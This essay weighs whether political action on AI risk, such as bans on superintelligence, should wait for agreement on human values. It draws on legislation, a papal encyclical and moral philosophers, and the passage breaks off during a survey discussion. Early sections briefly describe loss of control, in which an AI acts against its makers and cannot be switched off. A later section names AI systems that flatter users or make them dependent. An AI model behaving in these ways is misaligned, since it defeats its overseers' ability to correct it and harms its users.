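# Whether political action on AI risk must wait for agreed human values

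## What would have to be agreed, by whom, and before what

The AI transition is the period in which AI goes from a tool to a force that can do most human work and shape who holds power. Several large companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition, the philosopher William MacAskill considers the change bigger than those brought by electricity or the steam engine and compares it to the evolution of *Homo sapiens*.

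People fear several outcomes from advanced AI. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and nobody can correct it or switch it off. At worst, that ends in human extinction. Another is concentrated power. A company or government that commands the most capable systems could use them to dominate everyone else, even if the systems work as intended. Humans could also lose their say more slowly, as AI takes over the jobs and decisions that now oblige the powerful to listen to them. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 petition with more than 71,000 signatures, lists disempowerment, loss of control and extinction among its concerns. US senator Bernie Sanders objects to concentrated power. In his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he opposes leaving humanity's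 future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

The order in which societies make decisions about AI matters because some decisions may rule out others. This is usually called lock-in, where a state of affairs, such as the rule of one set of values, becomes practically impossible to reverse. A government that lets a company build a system nobody can switch off also gives up, perhaps without meaning to, every later choice that depends on switching it off. In the same Forethought essay, MacAskill expects the transition to involve decisions that could fix the course of the future indefinitely, and thinks the transition has already begun. Some heads of government now talk in similar terms. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, released by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham warns of "a dangerous tipping point" as AI advances towards systems that could build their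 successors without human direction.

On the values-first view, a shared conception of the good (a view of what makes a life or a society go well, or "flourish") must come before the main political decisions on AI. The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI* makes the underlying complaint that people let technology "drive where it may" and work out an ethics for it afterwards. It argues that they should have first deliberated about the future they want and then asked which paths lead there. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) makes a related appeal for a "new humanism", an updated account of why humans matter.

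On the harm-first view, politics should oppose clearly bad outcomes now and leave disputed questions about the good open. *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks readers only whether humanity should go extinct and give way to something bleak. Everyone who answers no can work together to stop the race to superintelligence, whatever they think about AI art, drones or self-driving cars. The coalition would fall apart if its members had to agree on a long list of other questions first.

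These two positions contradict each other only in some versions. "We need agreement first" doesn't specify what has to be agreed, who has to agree to it, or which decisions have to wait until they do.

### What is agreed

The most demanding agreement would be on ultimate ends, meaning a conception of the good itself. Joel Thayer, in *AI must serve human flourishing*, wants AI systems to rest on "a coherent vision of human flourishing". How much such a vision has to contain is open to dispute. The blog essay *The AI Debate We’re Not Having* calls for a shared vision that leaves people free in the details of daily life but is definite enough to help answer questions that concern "anyone alive", above all questions about technology. That is less than a complete philosophy, but it is still a lot to agree on, because the answers have to be the same for a monk and a software engineer.

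People could instead agree on a list of harms. A Catholic and someone who thinks that only pleasure matters can both put extinction on the list. The list need not explain what makes its entries bad, which a defender of the values-first view will see as a weakness. The New Atlantis passage raises this worry about related terms, saying that people invoke "privacy", "justice" or "equity" as if everyone had the same understanding of what the words mean and why they matter.

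States could also agree on a concrete rule for quite different reasons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, commits each party in Article I not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone within its borders from doing so. People who share a fear can still disagree about the rule. In September 2026, Sanders and the Democratic congressman Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised them for taking the risk seriously but declined to endorse the ban, preferring "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

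Finally, people can agree on a procedure that sets out who will decide and by what steps, and agree to accept the result. The Sanders and Casar bill relies on this for AI that falls short of superintelligence. Congress would set up a new federal department to write the safety rules instead of writing them itself.

Actual proposals mix these objects of agreement. Burnham asks states to accept one principle, that humans must always keep control of AI, and four "guardrails". One guardrail, that independent experts can check how developers manage risks, is close to a procedure. Another is that AI be "a force for good, not harm", with science and medicine as the examples of good. Governments with very different ideas of what is good could sign this, partly because it does not define "good".

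### Who agrees

If everyone has to agree, any one person can block action. Legislatures ordinarily need only a majority, so a bill against superintelligence needs enough votes in Congress and a president's signature (or enough votes to override a veto), but not every citizen's consent. A third possibility is to require agreement only among experts. That suits questions such as whether a system is controllable better than questions about how people should live. Even on the technical questions, someone has to choose the experts, which is one of the objections raised in The New Atlantis ("Who anoints the experts?").

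The agreement can also be among states, as in the draft treaty or the "Manchester Compact" that Burnham hopes to reach through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Not every state has to agree. Under the draft treaty, each party would help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent the development of superintelligence in countries that never signed, so states that did not agree to the rule could still have to live under it.

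How hard it is to reach agreement depends on both what must be agreed and who must agree to it. Philosophers have failed for more than two thousand years to agree unanimously on ultimate ends, while parliaments routinely find majorities for concrete rules. Both are called "agreement", but an argument that the first is hopeless doesn't apply to the second. *Keep the Coalition Large* cites the Cold War, when East and West each regarded the other as a terrible threat, yet recognised nuclear war as a different kind of danger and cooperated on a hotline and non-proliferation treaties. The parties were governments, and they shared a fear and some rules.

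### What waits

A restraint is a decision to limit or halt a kind of AI, and a permission is a decision to let someone build or use it. Agreement can be a condition for either, and which one it applies to matters greatly because a company may build AI where no law addresses it. If restraint has to wait for agreement, building continues in the meantime, whereas building stops if permission has to wait.

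The Superintelligence Statement calls for a prohibition that stays in force until certain conditions hold, which delays permission rather than restraint. Restraint is also being delayed in some current cases, for reasons that have little to do with values. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain intends to seek international agreement on safeguards before introducing its own AI law, though members of Parliament are pressing for stronger oversight at home. In the United States, Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

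The natural reason for that objection is rivalry between states. President Trump said the same week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Someone who thinks this way may have no doubt about which outcomes are good or bad and still refuse to act before China does. This objection differs from the values-first view because progress on shared values would not remove the obstacle.

Some people would wait for evidence rather than agreement. The campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) opposes this too, urging governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

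### Strong and weak forms

Each view has a stronger and a weaker form. Both forms of the values-first view require agreement on ultimate ends, but they differ on what must wait for that agreement.

- **Strong values-first:** no major decision on AI, whether a restraint or a permission, should come before agreement on ends.
- **Weak values-first:** only irreversible permissions must wait for agreement on ends. Restraints, and permissions that a government can later withdraw, need not.
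- **Strong harm-first:** no major decision on AI, whether a restraint or a permission, needs agreement on ends. Politics should judge both by the harms they risk or prevent.
- **Weak harm-first:** restraints against clearly bad outcomes need not wait for agreement on ends. Whether some permissions should wait is a further question.

On these definitions, the two weak views are compatible. The weak values-first view even implies the weak harm-first view, because if only irreversible permissions must wait, restraints need not. The strong values-first view conflicts with both harm-first views over restraints. The strong harm-first view conflicts with both values-first views over irreversible permissions, because its holders would grant one as soon as the feared harms were under control, even if people still disagreed completely about what the new power was for.

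Placing actual writers on this scheme takes some interpretation. The New Atlantis passage puts deliberation about ends before the choice of a path. Read literally, it supports the strong view, since stopping is one of the paths. But it criticizes people who let technology run ahead, and they are not usually the ones who want to stop it. Thayer wants a vision of flourishing and also calls transparency and accountability measures prerequisites for public trust, which fits the weak view better. On the other side, *Keep the Coalition Large* argues for the weak harm-first view. It covers whom to work with in order to stop something, but not how to decide what to allow afterwards.

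### A ban on superintelligence

The Sanders and Casar bill is a good test because it contains both kinds of decision. It would ban any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of the definition sets a lower bar than the usual meaning of the word, so even people who agree to ban "superintelligence" may have different systems in mind. Individuals who break the ban would face up to 20 years in prison. Development of other advanced AI would pause until the new department had rules in place, and companies would then need federal approval before deploying it. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*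 (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time, and reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported it.

Suppose Congress is about to vote on the ban alone, and Americans have not agreed on ultimate ends. The four views apply to this case as follows.

| View | Enact the ban now? | Lift the ban later? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong values-first | No, ends come first | Only after agreement on ends |
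| Weak values-first | Yes | Only after agreement on ends |
| Weak harm-first | Yes | Leaves the question open |
| Strong harm-first | Yes | When the feared harms are under control |

The top two rows both describe people who say that values must come first, but their views lead to opposite positions on the vote. On the weak view, permission to build superintelligence is the clearest example of a permission that has to wait. Where companies are free to build, a state can withhold that permission only by passing a restraint, so the weak view gives a reason to vote for the ban. Someone who holds the strong view has to vote against it, or at least ask for a postponement.

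The best reason to take the strong view is that a ban is not neutral about what is good. Successionists think that AI may rightly replace humanity if it would be a more valuable successor. To them, a permanent ban might rule out the best possible future, and a legislature that passes one has taken a side on what is valuable while claiming only to prevent harm. People with the more ordinary hope that superintelligence will end disease and poverty can also say that the legislature has decided, without argument, how much that hope is worth.

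Nobody can follow the strong view to the letter while companies are already building AI. The view requires both permissions and restraints to wait for agreement about ends. Letting the companies continue is arguably a permission, but the only way to stop them is a restraint, so one of the two requirements has to be dropped. Dropping the one on restraints leads to something close to the weak view. Dropping the one on permissions leaves the decision to the companies, which have no obligation to agree with anyone about ends.

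The weak view has its own difficulty, because people can disagree about which decisions are irreversible. Sanders and Casar would have their new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which assumes that people could still destroy one once it was built. Anyone who fears loss of control will doubt this, and so will count permission to build as irreversible. The ban looks easier to undo. "Permanent" in a statute means that it has no expiry date, and a later Congress can repeal it, though a treaty with many parties and its own inspectors would be harder to dismantle. But even a ban that can be repealed could have irreversible effects. If it delayed a cure, patients could die before it was repealed. Casar himself hopes for "medical breakthroughs" from AI, and stresses that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

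## The case for settling the goal first

Successionists can describe the future they want. In an essay for Vox published on 28 May 2026, Sigal Samuel argues that only a rival vision can answer theirs. According to its subtitle, the new humanism has to exist before the successionists "win".

Samuel's proposed humanism is less specific than the word "vision" suggests. It ends in pluralism, democratic choice and small steps. Pluralism gives up on a single model of the good human life. Democratic choice lets citizens decide their future, rather than philosophers or engineers. Small steps let a society begin without knowing where it will end up, and reverse course if it dislikes the results. People who accept all this agree on how to choose their future, but on very little about what it should contain.

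None of this is a reason to postpone restraint. Building superintelligence would be a very large step, and a parliament that forbids it is making a democratic choice. Samuel's race is against the successionists, and regulators don't have to wait for it to end before they act.

Eleven days before the essay, Vox ran Samuel's interview with Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at Edinburgh who also calls for a new humanism. The University of Edinburgh's *Vox.com Interview* (2026), a public record of the conversation, lists it as *How to Fall in Love with Humanity Again*. The subtitle is a complaint that tech culture has made contempt for humanity "feel enlightened". If that is right, the problem starts before anyone lists the harms, because people who think little of humanity won't put much effort into protecting it.

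Vallor's books don't supply a fixed goal either. *Technology and the Virtues* (2016) argues that technology now changes life too unpredictably for anyone to foresee which rules people will need. It recommends traits of character, such as humility, courage and care, that would serve people well in many possible futures. *The AI Mirror* (2024) compares AI systems to mirrors because they learn from records of what people have already said and done, and so carry the past forward, whereas humans have to keep remaking themselves. People acquire virtues by practice over a lifetime, so a legislature can't wait for its citizens to finish acquiring them before it passes laws.

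### Magnifica Humanitas

The most detailed of these appeals is an encyclical, a formal letter of teaching. Pope Leo XIV signed it on 15 May 2026, and it came out ten days later. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII responded to the "new things" of the industrial age.

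Leo XIV's first request in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is for "adequate regulatory tools", which he calls necessary (paragraph 5). He adds that the issue goes beyond regulation, because private and often transnational companies now drive technology and can outspend many governments. He then asks for "shared discernment" (paragraph 6), in which people work out together what lies behind the changes and where they want to go. Otherwise, he warns, they risk "letting the succession of emergencies dictate the direction of our path".

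Dealing with harms as they arise carries a real danger, which a harm-first politician has to take seriously. A government might respond sensibly to faked videos one year, a cyberattack the next and mass layoffs the year after, and the country could still end up somewhere nobody would have chosen.

But Leo XIV says that it is necessary to *begin* this discernment. He does not say in that paragraph that regulation must wait until the discernment is finished, and his later passages on governance rule that reading out. In paragraph 106 he defends "a slower pace in adopting AI" as responsible care, and he asks for robust legal frameworks and independent oversight because invoking ethics in the abstract is not enough. In paragraph 107 he calls for a politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", partly so that communities still have time to take part and ask questions.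 On this account, a slowdown makes the discussion of values possible, which reverses the order that the strong values-first view requires.

The encyclical is firmest on weapons, where Leo doesn't ask states to agree first on why human life is sacred. Paragraph 198 forbids people to entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. Paragraph 200 lists what it calls non-negotiable requirements for AI in war: people must be able to reconstruct how a system reached a decision, humans must keep effective control over lethal force, and states need a shared framework to curb the arms race.

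The passages on transhumanism show what discernment adds to regulation. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings and overcome their limits, and the more radical posthumanists expect humanity to surpass itself in a new evolutionary stage. Leo objects to treating the human being as something to perfect or surpass, not to the technology itself. He argues that people who hold this view will find it easier to accept that some lives are less useful or less worthy. If he is right that the idea leads people to harm the weak, a government that watches only for harms will notice the problem late.

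Leo also has a definite rival vision, in which people become "more than human" through God's grace. An atheist can't accept that, and Leo doesn't make it a condition for working together. In the encyclical, he contrasts the Tower of Babel, with its single language and single direction, with the rebuilding of Jerusalem under Nehemiah, who gave each family its own section of the wall. He repeats Pope Paul VI's view that the Church can't propose one response valid in every context. Yet he asks for more common ground than Samuel's procedures provide. He writes that democracy does not consist of rules and procedures alone (paragraph 134), and he quotes Pope Francis on the need for law to rest on a conviction that each human being is sacred (paragraph 133).

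None of Samuel, Vallor and Leo would make restraint wait for agreed values. They don't fit the weak values-first view perfectly either, because that view would let a society build superintelligence once it had agreed on ends. Leo holds that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed", and an agreement among successionists wouldn't change that.

### The argument from direction

These writers don't ask politicians to wait, so the strong values-first view needs its own argument. One is implicit in Leo's question about what goal humanity wants to orient itself "toward", and in The New Atlantis's complaint that people let technology take them wherever it leads. The argument has the following steps.

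1. Every AI policy, including the policy of doing nothing, moves society in some direction.
2. One direction is better than another only by some standard.
3. A policy binds the whole society, so its members must share the standard.
4. Therefore a society must settle on a shared standard before it chooses its AI policies.

If inaction counts as a policy, every policy steers toward some outcome. People also rely on moral standards when they think they are only preventing harm. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, gives the example of a chatbot that refuses to help build a bomb but may help someone run a factory farm more efficiently. Its developers have made a judgement about whose suffering counts, which is easy to miss when the chatbot's behaviour is described as "safety".

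However, a standard does not have to be a complete goal. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people can compare two options without knowing the ideal. They can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. Knowing the ideal may not help either, since someone who is sure that the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture ever painted still has to choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. Similarly, voters with no idea of a perfect health service can prefer a law that requires patients to be told when software has set their place on a waiting list over one that keeps it secret.

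If Sen is right, the second premise is true but isn't enough to support the values-first view. Comparing options requires some standard, just as comparing heights requires knowing what height is, but it doesn't require a final goal. Sen also accepts that such comparisons will leave some pairs of options unranked, which is a problem only for someone who hoped to rank everything before acting.

Sen compares mountains that are already mapped, though, while some AI policies lead to outcomes nobody has seen. The philosopher A. John Simmons made a related objection in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). A traveller trying to reach the highest peak may care little which of two lower peaks is higher, since the higher one may lead away from the goal. The traveller needs to know which of them lies on a path to the highest peak, and therefore where that peak is.

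In a hypothetical case, a government must choose between giving one national project a monopoly on advanced AI and licensing several firms under inspection. The monopoly is safer at first, but its later effects depend on what the country turns out to want.

| Option | Safety now | Final result if the goal is prosperity under expert rule | Final result if the goal is self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
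| One national project | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Several licensed firms | 5 | 7 | 8 |

The monopoly scores higher if the country considers only the next step. But if the country wants self-government, choosing the monopoly leaves it five points worse off in the end (3 instead of 8), which is the loss Simmons warns about. The loss is that large only if the country can't reverse its choice. If it could dissolve the monopoly later and lose one point by doing so, it would finish with 7, only one point lower than if it had known its goal from the start. Knowing the goal in advance therefore matters more when the choice is harder to reverse.

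The table also shows that people can make a reasoned choice without knowing the goal, even when they can't reverse it. Choosing the licensed firms risks losing at most two points (9 minus 7), while choosing the monopoly risks losing up to five. A cautious government could choose the firms for that reason alone. MacAskill's viatopia, an intermediate state on track for a near-best future, extends this kind of thinking to a whole society. This approach still requires a rough idea of which goals are plausible candidates.

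Simmons's argument therefore supports the weak values-first view more than the strong one. The reply to Sen works best against permissions that nobody can withdraw. It gives little reason to delay a rule that a later parliament can repeal, unless the delay itself closes off a path. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus argues in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) that people understand societies much like their own fairly well and distant ones badly. To follow Simmons, they may have to give up a nearby improvement they are sure of for a distant ideal they barely understand. AI makes that ideal unusually hard to understand, since the technology may change what people can do and perhaps what they want.

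The demand that everyone share the standard is harder to defend. Democracies constantly bind people to policies whose aims they reject, and the winners and losers of a vote need only agree to accept it. Leo XIV gives the demand some force by warning that if nobody can openly discuss the ethical frameworks developers put into AI systems, those who control the systems will impose their own moral vision on everyone else. That is a good reason for public argument and public control, but a weaker one for unanimity.

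A state can also settle the standard first without asking the public. As Laukkonen and colleagues note, Chinese law requires generative AI to align with core socialist values, which the Communist Party defines, and researchers have built tests and collections of rules to help developers comply. This standard is explicit and official, but citizens may not share it. Someone who wants a country to settle its values before building AI needs to say how it would do so, because the quickest way is by decree.

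The conclusion also goes further than the premises. They show at most that a policy *presupposes* a standard, not that a society must finish working out that standard first. A judge needs some idea of fairness to decide a case, but much of what lawyers now mean by fairness came from deciding cases. Leo's history of moral progress follows a similar pattern. It describes the founding of the Red Cross in 1863 and the long abolition of slavery as ways the desire for good took shape in laws and institutions, despite resistance and setbacks. The abolitionists changed consciences and laws over the same decades.

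### The argument from motivation

A defender of the values-first view can concede all this and still argue that a vision of something worth having must come first, because without it nobody will have the stamina for the political work. On this argument, stopping or steering AI will take years, and people who are only afraid will give up or look away.

Psychologists have studied fear as a tool of persuasion for decades, mostly in health campaigns. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 articles with more than 27,000 participants and found that frightening messages had a modest positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The average effect was *d* = 0.29, which means the group that got the frightening message scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than the comparison group. At that size, a random member of the frightened group would score higher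 than a random member of the comparison group about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The researchers identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

They also found that fear worked better when the message told people what they could do about the danger, which favours campaigns with a definite demand, such as a ban. Fear also worked better for things people do once than for things they must keep doing. The second finding is the best support in the data for the motivation argument, because keeping a movement alive takes repeated effort, unlike signing a petition.

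The evidence for hopeful messages is thinner. A gain-framed message tells people what they will get by acting ("use sunscreen and keep your skin healthy"), and a loss-framed one tells them what they will suffer by not acting. Kristel Gallagher and John Updegraff, in *Health Message Framing Effects on Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (2012), pooled 94 studies and found that gain frames did better at getting people to take preventive measures (a correlation of 0.083, or a *d* of about 0.17) but made no reliable difference to attitudes or intentions. Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen (2007) had earlier analyzed 93 studies of disease prevention and found a correlation of only 0.03 in favor of gain frames, which they traced mostly to messages about dental hygiene.

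The fear studies are evidence against the claim that fear can't motivate people, and the very small effects in the framing studies give little support to the claim that positive messages do much better. These numbers don't show that fear works better than hope, because the fear studies compared frightening messages with milder ones or with none, while the framing studies compared two ways of presenting the same advice. Also, no one in these studies joined a movement.

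A gain frame is also much less than a vision of the good. The sunscreen message has nothing in it about what healthy skin is *for*. A campaign against superintelligence could use a gain frame too ("vote for this and your children will still run their own country") and leave every deep question open. If a movement needs only hopeful wording, it can use that wording while taking the harm-first view.

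Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears (2008) combined studies of why people take part in collective action. They found that a sense of injustice, a belief that acting together can work, and identification with the group each had a medium-sized effect. Injustice is a response to a wrong, so people can mobilize *against* something. A new humanism might help with identification if it gave people a group to belong to. It could do that for the members of one movement even if the rest of society didn't agree to it.

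This last point is a problem for the whole argument. A vision that moves people is usually rich and particular. Leo's includes God, grace and the rebuilding of Jerusalem, and many Catholics will work harder for that than for "stakeholder engagement". A vision that everyone can share has to leave such things out, so the more a vision motivates people, the less likely a whole society is to agree on it. Movements can avoid the problem by letting each group bring its own vision, but then they give up on settling a common one first.

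### What "flourishing" means

Samuel's essay in Vox opens with a quote from Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress: "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" It is hard to think of a politician who would say the opposite. Critics of the values-first view suspect that people agree on "flourishing" only because each of them fills it in with what they already believe, and that they stop agreeing as soon as they have to decide something.

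People who agree that humans should flourish can still disagree about ageing. A transhumanist may say that people would flourish if medicine abolished it. Leo XIV thinks it right to relieve suffering, but holds that "humanity flourishes not despite limitations, but often through them", and names old age among those limitations. Their shared support for flourishing would not help a government decide whether to fund a programme to end ageing.

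Laukkonen and colleagues try to say what the word means without choosing one side's definition. They call most current safety work "negative alignment" because it trains AI systems to avoid harmful behaviour. They argue that this sets a minimum standard but leaves open what a good system would do. A chatbot can obey every prohibition and still flatter its users or make them dependent on it. "Positive alignment" would build systems that stay safe and actively support flourishing in ways users themselves choose.

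The paper draws on four families of theory to describe flourishing. Hedonic theories identify a good life with happiness. Desire theories identify it with getting what one wants, or would want on reflection. Objective-list theories count some things, such as friendship and knowledge, as good for people whether or not they want them. Perfectionist theories identify a good life with virtue and the development of human capacities. The paper treats flourishing as a mixture of all four, in which the parts can support each other. For example, courage can help someone reach a goal, and reaching it can make them happy. The paper also adds some values that recur across many cultures, including physical safety, relationships and the ability to make sense of one's life.

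This gives the word enough meaning to settle some questions. When a student asks for help with an essay, one AI system might write it, and another might help the student write it and need less help next time. Most students would probably rate the first system more highly that evening. The second does better on the paper's measures because it builds competence and independence. The paper proposes tracking these directly, through short-term signs such as a growing sense of autonomy and longer studies of whether users gain or lose skills.

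The account gets less informative when its parts conflict. An AI companion may make a lonely man happier but less willing to look for human company, which Leo considers the real danger of such systems. A hedonist might call the companion a success and a perfectionist might call it a failure, and a mixture of their theories doesn't determine whose judgment should prevail. The paper leaves the decision to the user or the user's community. This is reasonable for companions, but it makes the shared part of the account largely a rule about who decides, much as Samuel's humanism ends in democratic choice.

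The paper admits that the rule is not neutral. It proposes anchoring AI to values that at least don't rule out liberty and pluralism, and acknowledges that some cultures explicitly reject even values like free thought. It argues that any attempt at alignment starts from some cultural standpoint, and that many people will find the result "somewhere between non-optimal and actually harmful". It also concedes the main point of the harm-first view, that preventing harm has "clearer success criteria that can be broadly agreed upon" and that developers can say what a model should not do without defining flourishing.

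The paper's comparison with psychology also supports acting before the goal is settled. According to the paper, psychologists concentrated on mental illness for most of the twentieth century and only later built a science of well-being. The earlier work was incomplete, but psychologists could treat depression without first defining the good life. The paper's answer would be that AI developers who work this way are always late, dealing with harms one by one and sometimes only after the damage. A system with good aims might avoid flattery and manipulation without a separate rule against each. That is possible, but the paper's support for it is mostly the finding that positive psychology can reduce psychiatric symptoms in people, which may not apply to language models.

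Letting users decide also works only for things that users can have separately. A Benedictine abbey and a software company can run differently tuned assistants, and neither needs to care what the other chose. But they can't choose separately whether anyone on Earth builds superintelligence. If one laboratory builds it and loses control, the abbey is affected as much as the company. The paper's plural account of flourishing doesn't help with that decision, because people with different conceptions of the good still have to make a single choice together.

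## Whether people agree about harms more than about the good

According to the harm-first view, people who disagree about what is good can still make a joint decision about superintelligence, because they agree about what would be terrible. Philosophers defended versions of this idea long before anyone worried about AI, but they made three different claims that are easily confused: that evils are easier to know than goods, that they are easier to agree on, and that they are more important to deal with.

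Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Neighbours may all agree that a barking dog is a nuisance and also that it matters very little. A nurse may know that a hospital is mistreating patients when nobody else believes it. A coalition against some kind of AI needs agreement most of all, but agreeing on a list of harms won't keep it together if its members would make opposite trade-offs between them.

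### Popper, Jonas, Shklar and Gert

In his 1947 Brussels lecture *Utopia and Violence*, Karl Popper attacked a view very close to the argument from direction. On that view, a rational politician must settle on the best kind of state before looking for ways to reach it. Popper called this Utopianism and thought it led to violence. He argued that no science can choose between two ultimate ends, so people who disagree about them can't always settle the matter by discussion. Reaching an ideal society also takes a long time, and the plan works only if its aim stays fixed, which gives the planners a reason to silence anyone who might change it. Popper accepted that people can judge an action only by some aim, but denied that the aim has to be a final destination for history.

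Popper recommended "the elimination of concrete evils", for example by guaranteeing a minimum income or building hospitals. He thought people could agree fairly easily on the worst evils because these "are with us here and now", and those who suffer from poverty or war can describe them to others. Ideal goods, in his view, are known only from dreams, poets and prophets. He also considered misery the most urgent problem for public policy and wanted to leave happiness to private effort.

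His reason for expecting agreement fits some AI harms much better than others. People who lose their jobs to software can describe what happened to them, but nobody has lived through human extinction. He also insisted that no generation should be sacrificed for later ones, and a cancer patient could quote that against a ban on AI meant to protect posterity. (A superintelligence that killed everyone would kill the patient too, so the quotation wouldn't end the argument.)

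In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979), Hans Jonas argued that modern technology had given humans the power to ruin life on Earth and that they needed a new ethics to match it. Magnus Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, discusses Jonas's claim that perceiving the bad is "infinitely easier" than perceiving the good, and "less given to differences of opinion or taste". On this account, people feel revulsion before they understand why, and the revulsion shows them what they value. Roberto Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, quotes a shorter version: "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want."

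Jonas did not assume that people already agreed. As Ferguson explains, he was thinking mainly of slow environmental damage, and he believed that most people feel little about a disaster that will strike strangers who are not yet born. He therefore gave them a duty to imagine the disaster until they feared it. This duty is hard to reconcile with his claim that people perceive the bad without looking for it. People who have to imagine an evil may also imagine it differently. When asked to picture a hostile superintelligence, one person may imagine the end of the world, and another may think of a film they found unconvincing. Jonas called fear a useful "first word" in the search for goodness, but not the last, because he knew that what people fear most is not necessarily what most deserves fear.

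In *Putting Cruelty First* (1982), the political theorist Judith Shklar asked what follows if people treat cruelty as the worst thing anyone can do. She defined cruelty as deliberately inflicting physical pain on a weaker being to cause anguish and fear. She began with a devout Catholic friend who was irritated that liberals reduced everything to cruelty. He hated cruelty too, but for a believer the worst sin is pride, because it rejects God. Shklar concluded that most people might agree about right and wrong and still "differ enormously" in how they rank the vices.

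She later built a political theory, the liberalism of fear, on this ranking. Katharina Kaufmann's encyclopedia entry *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar* quotes Shklar's description of cruelty, and the fear it inspires, as an evil "which all of us know and would avoid if only we could". That is compatible with her earlier essay, since the Catholic friend also knew that cruelty was evil. But Shklar needed people to rank it first among evils, and she explains in the essay why many won't. Leo XIV, for example, could condemn every cruel use of AI without accepting her ranking.

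Cruelty also covers only some of the feared outcomes. A government that used AI to terrorise its opponents would be cruel in her sense, but a superintelligence that killed everyone as a side effect of another project would not be, because it wouldn't be trying to cause anguish. The liberalism of fear therefore gives a more direct reason to oppose concentrated power than to oppose loss of control. Some critics on the left consider this liberalism complacent and conservative. Edward Hall's *Complacent and Conservative?* replies that it can direct attention to the concrete situation of weak and powerless people, and so can support quite demanding reforms.

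The moral philosopher Bernard Gert gives the most exact version of the claim that people agree about harms. *The Usefulness of a Comprehensive Systematic Moral Theory* (Gert, 2011) names five harms that every rational person tries to avoid unless there is a reason to accept them: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom, and loss of pleasure. For example, someone might accept the pain of an operation in order to walk again. Philip Stratton-Lake (2005), reviewing Gert's *Common Morality*, explains that ten moral rules follow from these harms, starting with "do not kill" and including rules against deceiving people and breaking promises.

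Gert was equally exact about where agreement runs out. Even people who agree on all the facts can disagree in four ways:

- They rank the harms and benefits differently.
- They disagree about who, besides people responsible for their own actions, the moral rules protect. (Gert's examples are animals and fetuses.)
- They expect different results if everyone knows that some kind of exception is allowed.
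- They interpret a rule differently, for instance over whether switching off a patient's ventilator at the patient's request counts as killing.

He thought some of these disagreements have no correct resolution, and that this may be the best support a moral theory can give to democracy.

Gert's version is the easiest to defend because it is such a weak claim. It gives a coalition a list of five harms, but most political choices are between two harms on the list. A law against building superintelligence takes away some researchers' freedom, and loss of freedom is on the list, as is death. Few people would put one researcher's career plans above the lives of everyone on Earth, so a rough ranking is enough if both sides accept that these are the stakes. When the stakes are closer together, people who agree that all five are harms can still vote in opposite ways.

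### Suffering as the only harm

In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), the philosopher R. N. Smart replied to Popper's proposal to replace the greatest happiness of the greatest number with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. People left alive would suffer at least a little before they died naturally, so if the only aim of ethics were to reduce suffering, the ruler would have a duty to use the weapon.

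A politician who counted suffering as the only harm would not object to painless extinction, and might even welcome an AI system that could cause it. This doesn't refute everything Popper said in Brussels, because he was giving a rule for public policy and also demanded that people have an equal right to arrange their own lives. Gert avoids the problem too, because he lists death as a harm separate from pain.

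Both replies appeal to something besides suffering. If a painless death is bad, the obvious explanation is that it takes away a life worth having, and that explanation relies on a judgement about what is good. Gert could answer that rational people want to avoid death without first working out why. That is surely true of their own deaths, but it doesn't establish how much worse it is if everyone dies and nobody comes afterwards, which is the question that separates extinction from other disasters.

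### What ordinary people think about extinction

For *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked 2,507 people, drawn from the British and American public and British students, about human extinction. In the first study, of 183 Americans, 78 per cent thought that extinction would be bad. That is a large majority, though smaller than one might expect for such an obvious harm.

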